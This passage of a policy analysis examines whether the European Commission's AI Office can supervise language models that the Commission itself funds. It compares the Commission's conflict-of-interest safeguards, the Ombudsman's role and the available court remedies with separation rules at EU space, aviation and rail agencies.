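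MOTOE (2008) extended the reasoning to sport. The Greek association MOTOE wanted to organise motorcycle races, which under Greek law required the consent of ELPA, the national automobile club. ELPA organised races itself and made sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts for them. The Court held that Greece had broken EU law by giving such a body the power of consent without restrictions, obligations or review. ELPA's non-profit status made no difference.

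The Commission is not in ELPA's position under these rulings, although a commercial provider might say it is, since it supports one entrant and polices the others. The rulings rest on what are now Articles 102 and 106 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 102 forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and Article 106 stops Member States from using public or privileged companies to get round the competition rules. For this purpose, a public body counts as a company when it offers goods or services on a market. The Commission does not sell language models, and giving a grant is an exercise of public policy.

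The argument would be stronger if the Commission ordered a model and sold access to it. Even then, Article 106 is addressed to Member States, so a competitor would do better to rely on Article 41 of the Charter and cite RTT to illustrate why a supervisor's commercial interest creates legitimate doubt. Computing time is also closer to a service than a cash grant is, but it comes from EuroHPC, which does not supervise models.

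### What the amended AI Act requires of the Commission

In the AI Omnibus, the legislature enlarged the AI Office's powers but did not add a duty of independence for the Commission. The text that Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains no clause on the independence of the Commission or the AI Office in either the articles or the recitals. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records.

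The Omnibus protects the independence of national bodies that defend fundamental rights, and it lets the AI Office appoint "independent external experts and auditors" when it supervises AI systems. For the office itself, it adds a paragraph to Article 64 on adequate resources for enforcement, without affecting the budgetary procedure. A recital says the office should have enough permanent staff with the right expertise. More staff would help the office resist pressure from a large company, but would not separate its roles as funder and supervisor.

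For AI systems, the cross-references make the omission look odd. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, requires national authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias", the same words as in Article 70. The Omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of such an authority and applies several articles of that regulation to it, including those on recovering costs and on companies' procedural rights, but not Article 11, which contains the duty of independence. A lawyer could try to derive the duty from a recital that describes the AI Office as having all the "powers and responsibilities" of a market surveillance authority, but recitals only guide interpretation, and Article 70 addresses national authorities.

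Article 88, on general-purpose models, is more explicit about the Commission's freedom to organise itself. The Commission must entrust supervision to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". It may therefore decide where the office sits within its structure and what other work the office's staff do.

The AI Act prevents the Commission from supervising itself in one situation. When EU institutions use AI systems or put them on the market, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, oversees them. The Omnibus keeps this arrangement and excludes such systems from the AI Office's new powers. The legislature evidently saw the problem with letting the Commission inspect its own tools, but it provided no equivalent arrangement for general-purpose models that the Commission makes or funds.

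The Omnibus also contains two smaller protections, though only for AI systems. The AI Office may use information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit resembles the barrier that helped the Commission in Otis, but it is looser because one of the Act's purposes is to support innovation. If a national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement asks the AI Office to act, the office has four months to announce that it will or explain why it will not. A similar right for outsiders concerned about a funded model would partly address the suspicion of favouritism.

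### A legal defect or a policy choice?

The case for treating the missing clause as a legal defect rests on Article 41 of the Charter, which requires sufficient guarantees. The AI Act provides none that address the Commission's double role, although the legislature thought it necessary to impose a duty of independence on national authorities. A provider challenging a fine could even ask the Court to disregard Article 88 on the ground that it violates the Charter.

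That claim would probably fail. The treaties combine the two roles, and the Court tolerated a comparable combination in Ziegler. The Charter also still applies where the AI Act has no provision, as the Omnibus expressly states for the AI Office's powers over AI systems. No general rule of EU law requires the Union to organise its own administration the way it requires Member States to organise theirs.

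The Commission can add that the treaties already make it "completely independent" and forbid its members to take instructions from any government or other body. Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DD v FRA* (2024), similarly requires staff to work objectively and impartially and not to take instructions from anyone "outside" their institution. These rules help protect against outside pressure, but not against a conflict within the Commission, where officials are supposed to follow their superiors' instructions.

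The EU therefore chose to set different demands for Member States and for itself, and it had a decent reason. National governments owned telephone companies and had local industries to protect, while the Commission could present itself as a neutral overseer. That reason has weakened now that the Commission backs European models in the name of technological sovereignty, much as a government backs a national champion, though the Commission doesn't own them.

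An individual decision can still be unlawful if an official or expert with a conflict of interest worked on the case. A court would then annul that decision, but the AI Office would remain part of the Commission. A provider that won could therefore face the same institution when the procedure was repeated, with different people handling the case. Only the Commission, through its power to organise its own services, or the EU legislature can separate funding from supervision.

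## Which safeguards of independence apply today?

Most of the safeguards around the AI Office address private conflicts of interest, such as an official owning shares in an AI company. Providers also have good protection against unfair penalties. If the Commission were too lenient with a model it had funded, the remedies would come mainly from bodies that can criticise it but not overrule it.

### Rules on officials' private interests

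The Staff Regulations, the law that governs the EU's civil servants, apply to everyone who works in the AI Office. Officials may not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, "in particular, family and financial interests". They must report such an interest, and the Commission can then reassign the matter. If a company is under the Commission's authority, officials also may not hold a stake in it large enough to affect their independence. The Commission enforces these rules itself and can discipline staff who break them.

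An investigator with a large holding in AMD, whose subsidiary co-leads OpenEuroLLM, would have to report that holding before working on Prelude 9B. But an investigator who used to manage OpenEuroLLM's grant might not have to report that role, because the examples in the rule come from private life.

The Commission can bar departing officials from working on their old files. *Search inquiries*, the European Ombudsman's list of inquiries into maladministration in EU institutions, includes a case about a former manager in the Commission's competition department who joined a law firm and later a large company. The Commission had listed the cases the manager could not work on and updated the list after the manager left. The Ombudsman found no fault with this. DG CNECT could draw up a similar list for an official who moves from a funding unit to an enforcement unit, but the Staff Regulations do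 not require one.

Article 61 of the Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU spends its budget, is broader in one respect because it also requires people who handle EU money to deal with situations that outsiders could objectively perceive as a conflict of interests. The listed causes include family, emotional life, economic interest and "political or national affinity", so the rule could cover a Czech official who favoured OpenEuroLLM because a Czech university leads it. But the article applies only to individuals, since the list ends with "any other direct or indirect personal interest". It also applies only to work on the budget, so it covers approving an instalment of OpenEuroLLM's grant but not judging Prelude's copyright policy for the AI Office.

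An official who suspects a conflict under Article 61 must report it to the senior official responsible for the spending, who confirms in writing whether one exists. In a Commission department, that senior official is normally the director-general, who at DG CNECT is also in charge of enforcement.

### Evaluators, auditors and a missing rule

Outside experts help to score grant proposals, which makes it harder for officials to choose a favourite. These experts must also be free of conflicts of interest, but checks on them can fail. An applicant for an EU grant in Africa complained that an expert who had helped to develop the project worked for a competing applicant. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly assessed the complaint. She made no formal recommendation on the point because the Commission had already awarded the grant.

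A newer problem is evaluators' use of AI. The Ombudsman began to examine the safeguards in February 2026 after a complaint from a Polish company (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals*, 2026). In October she asked the Commission to keep better records of such use (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Without records, a losing applicant could not find out whether an expert had used a rival's chatbot to assess its language model proposal.

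Even perfect evaluators would protect only the choice of project. After that choice, the Commission has a project to defend and the experts are no longer involved.

The Commission's Internal Audit Service could examine that later stage. It checks how departments manage their risks, and it could suitably audit the risk that DG CNECT's funding role affects its supervision. No such audit is publicly known. The service makes recommendations, and a committee of commissioners and outside members follows them up. The European Commission (2026) lists the committee's three current outside members among its own special advisers, attached to the commissioner for the budget.

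The most direct safeguard would be a rule that keeps funding staff out of enforcement cases, or at least makes them wait before moving to enforcement work. The AI Office has no publicly known rule of this kind. The 2024 decision that created the office does not contain one, and the European Commission mentions none on the office's page. DG CNECT may have internal instructions, but providers and publishers cannot rely on them without seeing them.

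### The Siemens chair as AI adviser

The rules on private interests were publicly tested in June 2026, when the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he advises Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, without pay, until March 2027. His subjects include data centres, supercomputing and large language models. The post gives him no enforcement power, but one of the people he advises is responsible for enforcement.

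Under the Commission's rules, the commissioner who appoints a special adviser is also responsible for making sure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. The adviser signs a declaration that there is no such conflict.

Critics objected within days. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the company had fought the rules and "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that forty-one centre-left members had asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full conflict-of-interest assessment.

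Four campaign groups made the most detailed objections in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a letter of 10 June. They pointed to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power to data centres, and of Temasek, an investment fund with holdings in Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba. They also cited American stock-market filings showing that he still owned more than $4 million of shares in the AI company C3.ai.

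The Commission answered that it had made a thorough assessment before the appointment and found no conflict. Snabe would suspend his roles at C3.ai and on Google Cloud's advisory board, but Cuomo (2026) reported that he did not have to give up the Siemens chair. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) adds that the Commission promised specific safeguards for after he leaves the post. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi that it was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the adviser was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

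This answer is partly reasonable, since someone who knows how industry uses AI will usually have worked in industry, and the commissioners can ignore Snabe's advice. But suspending a board seat does not affect any shares he holds. Keeping him away from questions that affect Bloom Energy would also be difficult, because the Commission emphasised data centres in his job description. Regnier's remark is an odd defence, since the rules on special advisers also apply to those who promote innovation.

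In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that Snabe had advised commissioners to raise productivity with AI rather than chase American and Chinese models. This may be good advice, though it hardly helps EUROPA. It is also what one would expect from the chair of a company that puts AI into factories. Because nobody can tell from the advice alone whether his interests influenced it, conflict-of-interest rules have to apply before an adviser starts.

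*TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that the campaign groups wrote six days before Snabe's contract began on 16 June and were still waiting for a reply on 10 September. The Ombudsman then opened an inquiry, which MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes as a request to put right the failure to reply. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists a second case, dated 12 November, on whether the appointment complied with the Staff Regulations and the rules on special advisers.

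Earlier cases suggest that any finding will come late. The previous Ombudsman closed a complaint about another special adviser after the Commission admitted shortcomings in its conflict-of-interest assessment, but by then the adviser's contract had expired (O'Reilly, 2021). Political pressure can work faster. In 2024 a backlash forced von der Leyen to withdraw the appointment of Markus Pieper, a member of her party, as envoy for small businesses.

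### The scientific panel and the AI Board

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, so its members need to be independent of the companies that make such models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) provides for 60 experts with renewable two-year terms. No member may be employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, when applying or during the term. Members must publish a declaration of interests covering jobs, shares, close relatives and research support over the past five years.

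The call does not mention EU-funded projects, so whether a researcher on OpenEuroLLM could join the panel depends on who the provider of its model Prelude is. If the provider is Charles University, the coordinator, its employees cannot join, but a researcher at the University of Oslo, another consortium member, could argue that Oslo merely took part. That argument is much weaker if the whole consortium is the provider. Someone who works on a funded project that releases no model, such as one that collects language data, could probably join.

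Read literally, the exclusion is very wide. A university that offers its students a chatbot under its own name might count as a provider of an AI system, which would exclude all its staff, even those who have never worked on the chatbot. The Commission presumably reads the rule more narrowly. But the Court's ruling on the medicine Hopveus suggests that a shortage of experts would be a weak reason for reading it too loosely.

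Researchers probably have to list a Commission grant on the declaration, because the form covers support from governmental and international organisations with an interest in the field. Commission officials then decide whether the grant creates a conflict of interest. They can reject a candidate or exclude a member from particular discussions and votes. For a researcher on a funded project, the Commission would be deciding whether its own funding had compromised the researcher.

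The panel is more independent of providers than of the Commission. The Commission appoints the panel's members and can dismiss them if they no longer meet the requirements. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and, after consulting the panel's chair, may choose who drafts an alert. The panel's opinions are normally public, but the secretariat need not publish them if doing so would disclose "strategic interests of the Union". An official unsure whether to publish could try to apply that exception to criticism of a flagship European model.

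Sixty outside experts would still be hard to keep quiet about a serious danger, even though the Commission need not act on their alerts.

The AI Board, which represents the member states, is further from the Commission's hierarchy. Because the Board is informed of the panel's alerts, a representative could ask why the AI Office had never followed up on an alert about EUROPA. But the Board cannot order an investigation, and some of its members' governments have their own interests. Italy, for example, is home to Leonardo and Domyn.

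### The provider's rights in a case

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Before the Commission takes a measure against a provider, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The Commission must state the exact grounds for the measure and explain how to challenge it. In fining cases, the provider also has the right to see the file.

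These rights would help OpenEuroLLM if an official wanted to punish Prelude to prove the Commission's neutrality. OpenEuroLLM could argue that the evidence was weak, or that the office had accepted the same copyright policy from a private company. A provider that was fined while a funded rival was not could make similar arguments, although it would seldom have access to the rival's file.

Article 94 gives no rights to a publisher whose articles appear in Prelude's training data, because the publisher is not the provider. The right to be heard also applies only when the Commission plans to act.

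### Why inaction is hard to take to court

A provider normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it, and the courts can examine whether the people who handled the case were impartial. Anyone else must usually show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. A competitor with one of many chatbots on the market would struggle to show this.

Inaction is even harder to challenge. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. If the small company with the writing assistant built on Prelude hears nothing about its complaint, it must first call on the Commission to act, and the Commission then has two months to define its position. If the office sends a letter explaining that it will not take up the case, that normally ends this kind of action. The company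 would have to challenge the letter instead, and the Commission could argue that the letter has no legal effect.

Even if the judges accepted the case, the company would need to show that the Commission had a duty to act, and the AI Act rarely imposes one. Since *Star Fruit* (1989), the EU courts have refused to let private parties challenge the Commission's choice not to pursue a member state, because the Commission has discretion over whether to start proceedings. A court could apply the same reasoning to the Commission's choices about model providers.

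Competition law is a better analogy for the company. Someone with a legitimate interest who complains about a cartel can obtain a formal rejection and challenge it in court. The AI Act does not clearly grant this right, although the Commission must hear a complainant before it closes proceedings that began with the complaint. The company would therefore have its best chance if the Commission opened proceedings and later dropped them, and would probably lose if the Commission never opened any.

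Member states and the European Parliament can sue without showing that a decision concerns them individually, but they would face the same problem of discretion. The publisher can bypass the Commission in one way, by bringing a copyright claim in a national court against those who copied its articles. Someone worried that a funded model is dangerous has no obvious private claim of this kind.

### The Ombudsman

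The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, can investigate inaction by the Commission. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to her, even if they are not personally affected, and her staff can inspect Commission files that the complainant may not see. She cannot annul a decision or order an investigation of a model. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman*, EU institutions followed her proposals for a solution in 89 per cent of cases and accepted 78 per cent of the suggestions she made at the end of inquiries.

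Several of the European Ombudswoman's inquiries concern the AI Office's work. One began in February 2026, after a member of Parliament complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models excused some providers from recording energy use that the AI Act requires them to record. The Commission had replied that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In October she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Another inquiry concerns the private bodies that write technical standards for AI. In November 2026 she announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness about their work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance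 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A complaint about consultants comes closer to a conflict of roles. The AI Office had hired Wavestone and Intellera, among others, to support the drafting of the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two campaign groups planned to complain to the Ombudsman because Wavestone helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The Commission's tender had excluded organisations with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". The Commission so considers the interests of a contractor's whole organisation as well as those of the people who do the work, but it has no published equivalent for its own departments.

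None of these inquiries concerns leniency towards a funded model, and Prelude is too new to have prompted one. But on 3 December 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on her own initiative into how the Commission handles infringement complaints (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026). Such complaints allege that a member state has broken EU law, so the term does not usually cover complaints about model providers. The inquiry shows that she is willing to examine the Commission's overall pattern of handling complaints, which would be the best way to detect favouritism.

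### Auditors, Parliament and access to documents

The European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the Commission, can examine both the OpenEuroLLM grant and EuroHPC's accounts. It can also audit how well the Commission enforces the law, as it did in a 2020 report on merger control and antitrust work, and could do this for the AI Act. An audit could compare how the Commission treats funded and unfunded providers, which no single complainant can do. But it would take a long time, and the auditors could not reopen a case.

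Parliament can question commissioners, and each year it decides whether to approve how the Commission has spent the budget. It can also force the entire Commission to resign, but that is far too drastic for a dispute over a training-data summary. Its main power here is legislative. Together with the Council, it could write a separation rule into the AI Act, but it has just amended the Act without adding one.

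EU citizens and residents can ask for Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001. They could request the grant reviews of OpenEuroLLM, or any internal instruction that separates funding staff from investigators. If the Commission does not reply by the final deadline, its silence counts as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. Outsiders have a weaker remedy when the Commission ignores a suspected breach of the AI Act.

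The exceptions are wide, though, and protect commercial interests and investigations. The Commission invoked both when a journalist asked for a risk report that the platform X had filed under the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* describes how the Commission relied on a general presumption against disclosure without assessing the report itself. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission assess the report, but the Commission declined, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*. The Commission could well treat a request for its file on EUROPA the same way.

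The table sets each safeguard against the risks of private interest, unfair severity and leniency towards a funded model.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Private interests | Unfair severity | Leniency towards a funded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff Regulations and special-adviser rules | Commission | Yes | If a private interest is the cause | If a private interest is the cause |
| Financial Regulation, Article 61 | Senior spending officials | Yes, for people who handle EU money | In grant decisions, if a private interest is the cause | In grant decisions, if a private interest is the cause |
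| Outside evaluators | Commission | Yes, with uneven checks | No | When choosing projects, not when supervising them |
| Internal audit | Internal Audit Service | Can examine controls | Can examine controls | Can examine controls and recommend changes |
| Rule separating funding and enforcement staff | None publicly known | – | – | – |
| Scientific panel | Commission appoints; AI Office and Joint Research Centre check interests | Yes, for ties to providers | Little | Can send alerts, which the Commission need not follow |
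| AI Board | Member states | No | Can comment before an evaluation | Can ask questions |
| Article 94 and rules on proceedings | Commission, then EU courts | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| EU courts | Judges | Yes, if there is a decision to challenge | Yes | Rarely |
| Ombudsman | Ombudsman | Yes, without binding force | Yes, without binding force | Yes, without binding force |
| Court of Auditors | Auditors | Can examine controls | Can examine enforcement in general | Can compare cases, after the event |
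| Parliament | Members of Parliament | Questions and political pressure | Questions and political pressure | Questions, budget control and new legislation |
| Access to documents | Commission, then EU courts | Can reveal them | Can reveal it | Can reveal it, unless an exception applies |

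## How do EU agencies oversee projects that the Union finances?

The EU's satellite programme already has the kind of separation rule that the AI Office lacks. In the agency that runs the Union's navigation satellites, staff who check security may not do any other work for the agency, and the European Commission has no vote on the resulting decisions. The Union also finances projects in aviation, rail and medicines, where decentralised agencies (EU bodies with their own legal personality, board and director) check some of the results.

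These arrangements differ in who pays, who approves, who appoints and funds the approver, and what separates the approver from the funding. They also differ in whether the approver has ever refused or delayed a Union project. An approver that never has may lack independence in practice, or applicants may be fixing problems before they apply.

### Security approval for Galileo and EGNOS

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, its counterpart to the American GPS. EGNOS corrects and checks satellite navigation signals over Europe so that aircraft and other users can rely on them. The Union owns both systems and budgeted about €9 billion for them for 2021 to 2027. According to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*, the Union took over ownership of a Galileo ground antenna in Belgium in May 2026 from the European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental organisation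 outside the EU.

The EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) manages the operation of both systems and promotes them to businesses. It has 211 staff and is based in Prague, according to Evroux (2026), in *Regulation on the European Union Space Services Agency*. It also houses the Security Accreditation Board, which decides whether the systems are secure enough to launch and operate. EUSPA is the closest parallel to the AI Office because one organisation operates, promotes and approves the same satellites.

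Regulation 2021/696 separates the board from the rest of EUSPA. It requires the board to take its decisions "in a strictly independent manner", free from the influence of the Commission, the bodies that run the satellites, and EUSPA's own director and administrative board.

The Security Accreditation Board has one member from each of the 27 member states, one from the Commission and one from the High Representative, who leads EU foreign policy. Only the member states vote. If they cannot reach consensus, they decide by qualified majority, which requires 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a government with a large space industry cannot force an approval alone. The board elects its chair for two years and can dismiss the chair by a two-thirds majority.

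The chair's power over staff is probably the strongest protection. EUSPA's administrative board must delegate to the chair the power to recruit, assess, promote and discipline everyone who works on accreditation. A director who wants a launch to go ahead therefore does not decide whether to promote an inspector whose findings delay it. EUSPA's *EU Space SAB* describes a department that serves only the Security Accreditation Board and carries out inspections, audits and simulated cyberattacks.

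EUSPA's *Rules of Procedure of the European Union Space Programme Security Accreditation Board* (2025) let the voting members split a discussion into three phases. Everyone first considers the facts, the member states then seek agreement among themselves, and everyone meets again before the final decision. The Commission may attend and explain the consequences of a refusal, but the governments can discuss the case without it. Members declare their jobs, shareholdings, outside funding and close relatives' interests every year, and must stay out of any item on which they have a conflict. Contractors invited to a meeting are presumed to have a conflict of interest unless they show otherwise.

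The Security Accreditation Board is less independent in its funding. It writes its own part of EUSPA's work programme, including the staff and funds it needs, and the administrative board must adopt that part unchanged. But EUSPA's director drafts the budget in consultation with the chair, and the Commission decides how much to propose to Parliament and the Council for the whole agency.

The board's independence has other limits. The Commission sets the general security requirements that the satellites must meet. National authorities accredit the sites on their own territory, and the board builds on their decisions. The board's timetable must not "hamper" the programme's. If the board thinks its independence is under threat and EUSPA does not solve the problem, the Commission examines the matter and chooses the remedy, though the threat could come from the Commission itself.

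The board takes about 200 decisions a year. It has authorised a major upgrade of Galileo's ground equipment and two launches from Cape Canaveral, according to a leaflet about the board hosted by SMG Conferences. No refusal is publicly known. This is weak evidence of leniency, because much of the board's work is classified and an operator who expects an objection can correct the fault before asking for a decision.

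The comparison with language models fails in several ways. The Union owns Galileo, whereas the consortium owns Prelude 9B, so supervisors are arguably more tempted to be lenient in space. Models, unlike satellites, also need no approval before release. Most importantly, the board examines only the Union's own systems and the services connected with them. It does not supervise GPS, so it cannot favour Galileo over a competitor. The AI Office supervises both funded models and their commercial rivals, so a similar board for language models would need rules on equal treatment as well as independence.

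National governments are also better placed to judge satellites than language models. They use Galileo's encrypted service for their own security, so a careless approval would harm them. But some would benefit from a lenient decision on a model built by a company in their country.

### A proposal to count silence as approval

In April 2026 the Commission proposed a new law for the European Union Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) that would rename it the European Union Space Services Agency and raise the Union's contribution from €525.7 million over seven years to €979.6 million over the next seven. The text, circulated by the Council, keeps the phrase "strictly independent manner" but would give the Commission more influence over the Security Accreditation Board.

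| Matter | Rules today | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No decision from the board | The project has no approval | In "duly justified cases" the Commission may ask for a decision within three months; silence then counts as approval |
| The board's money and staff | The Commission has no vote on the board | The board can decide only if the Commission votes in favour |
| Discussions without the Commission | Member states may hold them | The Commission must consent in writing and receive the documents |
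| The chair's powers over staff | The administrative board must delegate them | The administrative board may suspend them in exceptional circumstances |
| Other work for accreditation staff | Forbidden within the agency | Forbidden only if it may hinder their independence |

The most important change concerns what happens when governments fail to agree. At present, their disagreement holds up a launch, so its supporters have to win them over. Under the proposal, the launch could go ahead if governments still disagreed after three months. Inaction would then help the project, as it does at the AI Office.

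The Commission has a reasonable case for setting the board a deadline. It is responsible for carrying out the space programme, and a board of 27 governments can be slow. If a satellite misses its launch, users may get a worse service and the Union may face a larger bill. But when the deadline passes, the law could just as well require the board to explain its delay or hold a vote, rather than treat the matter as approved.

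The Commission's veto over the Security Accreditation Board's money and staff is harder to defend. The Commission says the veto aligns the board with EUSPA's administrative board, where some decisions already need the Commission's support. But the administrative board runs the agency, while the Security Accreditation Board checks the agency's work. If the Commission disliked a series of inspections, it could refuse to fund more inspectors without having to vote on any satellite's accreditation.

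The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other groups, views the three-month rule "with caution" and insists that it must not compromise safety. In its full opinion, the committee says the reason for keeping the board separate is to prevent conflicts of interest between deploying a system and assessing its security. Nicodemos Damianou, the Cypriot minister who chaired the member states' talks in May, told Agence Europe that the board's independence "remains a major concern for many Member States".

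Evroux notes that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The Commission argued that the proposal mainly reproduced existing law, which is true of much of the text but not of these changes. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 4 December 2026 (Κωστάκη, *Συμβούλιο Ανταγωνιστικότητας*, 2026; Europa Press, *Los 27 acuerdan mejorar la capacidad de respuesta ante amenazas*, 2026). Parliament must also agree before the new rules can apply. The Commission wants them to apply from January 2028.

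The dispute shows how a separation within one body can weaken. The proposed changes concern deadlines, budgets and who may attend meetings, although nobody has proposed abolishing the Security Accreditation Board or removing its independence.

### Aviation: certifying the EGNOS provider

EGNOS needs a second approval, for aviation safety, from an agency other than EUSPA. EUSPA is responsible for the system but pays a company, the European Satellite Services Provider (ESSP), to deliver the EGNOS services. EGNOS (2022), the system's website, reported that EUSPA had signed a new contract with ESSP in September 2022. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies ESSP and oversees its work.

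Under Regulation 2021/696, security approval is separate from EASA's approval, so a favourable security decision does not bind EASA. The Security Accreditation Board and EASA signed an agreement in 2023 to coordinate their work on EGNOS.

EASA's management board, on which the member states and the Commission vote, appoints the executive director from candidates the Commission proposes. EASA receives a contribution from the EU budget and charges fees for certification, so the companies it examines pay for much of that work. ESSP earns its EGNOS income under a contract with EUSPA, so some Union money probably returns to EASA as fees. This does not give EASA a stake in the success of EGNOS, since it charges other providers too.

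In this respect, aviation oversight resembles AI supervision more closely than the satellite board does. EASA (2025) lists a valid certificate for ESSP, the Union's contractor, issued in September 2024, alongside certificates for other organisations, including Aireon, an American company that tracks aircraft by satellite. A company that suspected EASA of treating ESSP leniently could compare its own treatment with the published rules that apply to both.

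The approval is an obstacle even for a system that the Union has paid for. EGNOS began its free open service in October 2009, but its signal still carried a message telling aircraft not to use it. To remove the message, ESSP needed a certificate as an air navigation provider, which it received in July 2010 after inspectors reviewed its documents and audited its sites. According to a notice from EGNOS, the company planned to remove the message on 2 August, and the Commission would declare the safety service available after three months of operation. The Commission made the declaration in March 2011, so aviation could not fully use the signal until about 17 months after the open service began.

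National authorities, not EASA, issued that first certificate. ESA's *ESSP certified as Air Navigation Service Provider* lists the French aviation authority and its counterparts in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. ESSP's shareholders are seven national air navigation providers, one from each of those countries except Belgium. The French shareholder and the French safety authority belonged to the same government directorate. There is no sign that this affected the result, but it was the same kind of conflict of roles that now exists in the AI Office. EASA's oversight largely removes the conflict at ESSP, because EASA owns no share of the company and runs no air traffic service.

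EASA's later work with ESSP suggests that its checks take time. EASA announced in *Certification of ESSP as pan-European data link provider via SATCOM* that it had certified the company for a separate satellite service, which carries messages between pilots and controllers. The trade publication Air Traffic Management reported that EASA's investigation took more than 18 months and included four audits. However, no EASA refusal of EGNOS is publicly known.

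EUSPA may soon need approval from another EU agency, EASA. The Commission's proposal for EUSPA includes design and production tasks for EGNOS under EU aviation law, which provides for EASA to approve organisations that do such work. The AI Act provides for no such arrangement when the Commission funds a model.

EASA also helps the Commission choose research themes and advises Union-funded projects. Clean Aviation, a partnership between the EU and the aviation industry, can receive up to €1.7 billion from Horizon Europe to develop aircraft that emit less. It makes sense for engineers designing a hydrogen engine to ask early what evidence EASA will require before the engine may be used on passenger flights. EASA staff may grow attached to a design they helped to shape, but detailed certification standards limit that risk, because an applicant must still produce the evidence and a competitor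 can ask for the same treatment.

EASA can check how accurate a navigation signal is, how often it fails and how quickly pilots learn of a failure, and international civil aviation standards set the acceptable values. Language models have no equivalent standards. The AI Office has to decide whether a summary of training data is "sufficiently detailed". Separating the AI Office from DG CNECT would remove the sponsor from that decision, but would not make it as precise as an aviation audit.

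### Rail: approving signals that grants help to build

The Union's funding of railway signalling most closely resembles its funding of language models. European countries developed different signalling systems, so trains that cross borders may need several sets of equipment. The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) is meant to replace them with a common system that shows drivers how fast they may go and can brake the train. The Union supports its installation with grants, mainly from the Connecting Europe Facility, the Union's programme for transport, energy and digital networks. An executive agency of the Commission manages the grants, and national railway bodies usually own the track and signals.

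The EU Agency for Railways in Valenciennes, France, does not pay the grants. Like EASA, it has a management board of member states and the Commission, and the board appoints the director from candidates the Commission proposes. Its income comes from the EU budget and from fees.

Article 19 of the EU's 2016 directive on railway interoperability requires the agency to check plans for trackside ERTMS equipment before the railway invites bids. The railway submits the technical solution and evidence that it will work with the trains expected to use the line. Once the file is complete, the agency has two months to approve the plan or point out its deficiencies. The railway can then correct the plan, or dispute the agency's view and eventually appeal to an independent board. After the equipment is built, the national safety authority decides whether it may enter service.

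Reviewing the plans before installation protects public money as well as passengers. A defect costs little to correct at that stage, but if it is found after installation, equipment may have to be replaced along hundreds of kilometres of track. The agency can also apply the same technical specifications whether or not a line has a Union grant.

The European Court of Auditors' 2017 special report on ERTMS showed why such a check was needed. By the end of 2016, railways had equipped only about 8 per cent of the main European corridors, even though the EU had set aside roughly €4 billion for the system between 2007 and 2020. Railways had installed different versions, so no train unit could run on every equipped line. Grant conditions alone had not produced a common system. The auditors also asked the Commission to assess whether the agency had enough resources for its role as the authority in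 charge of the system.

Many railways and train operators saw high costs and little immediate benefit for themselves. The auditors did not blame the slow progress on an approver refusing permission. The agency began checking trackside plans only in 2019, so the 2017 findings can't be used to judge whether those checks work.

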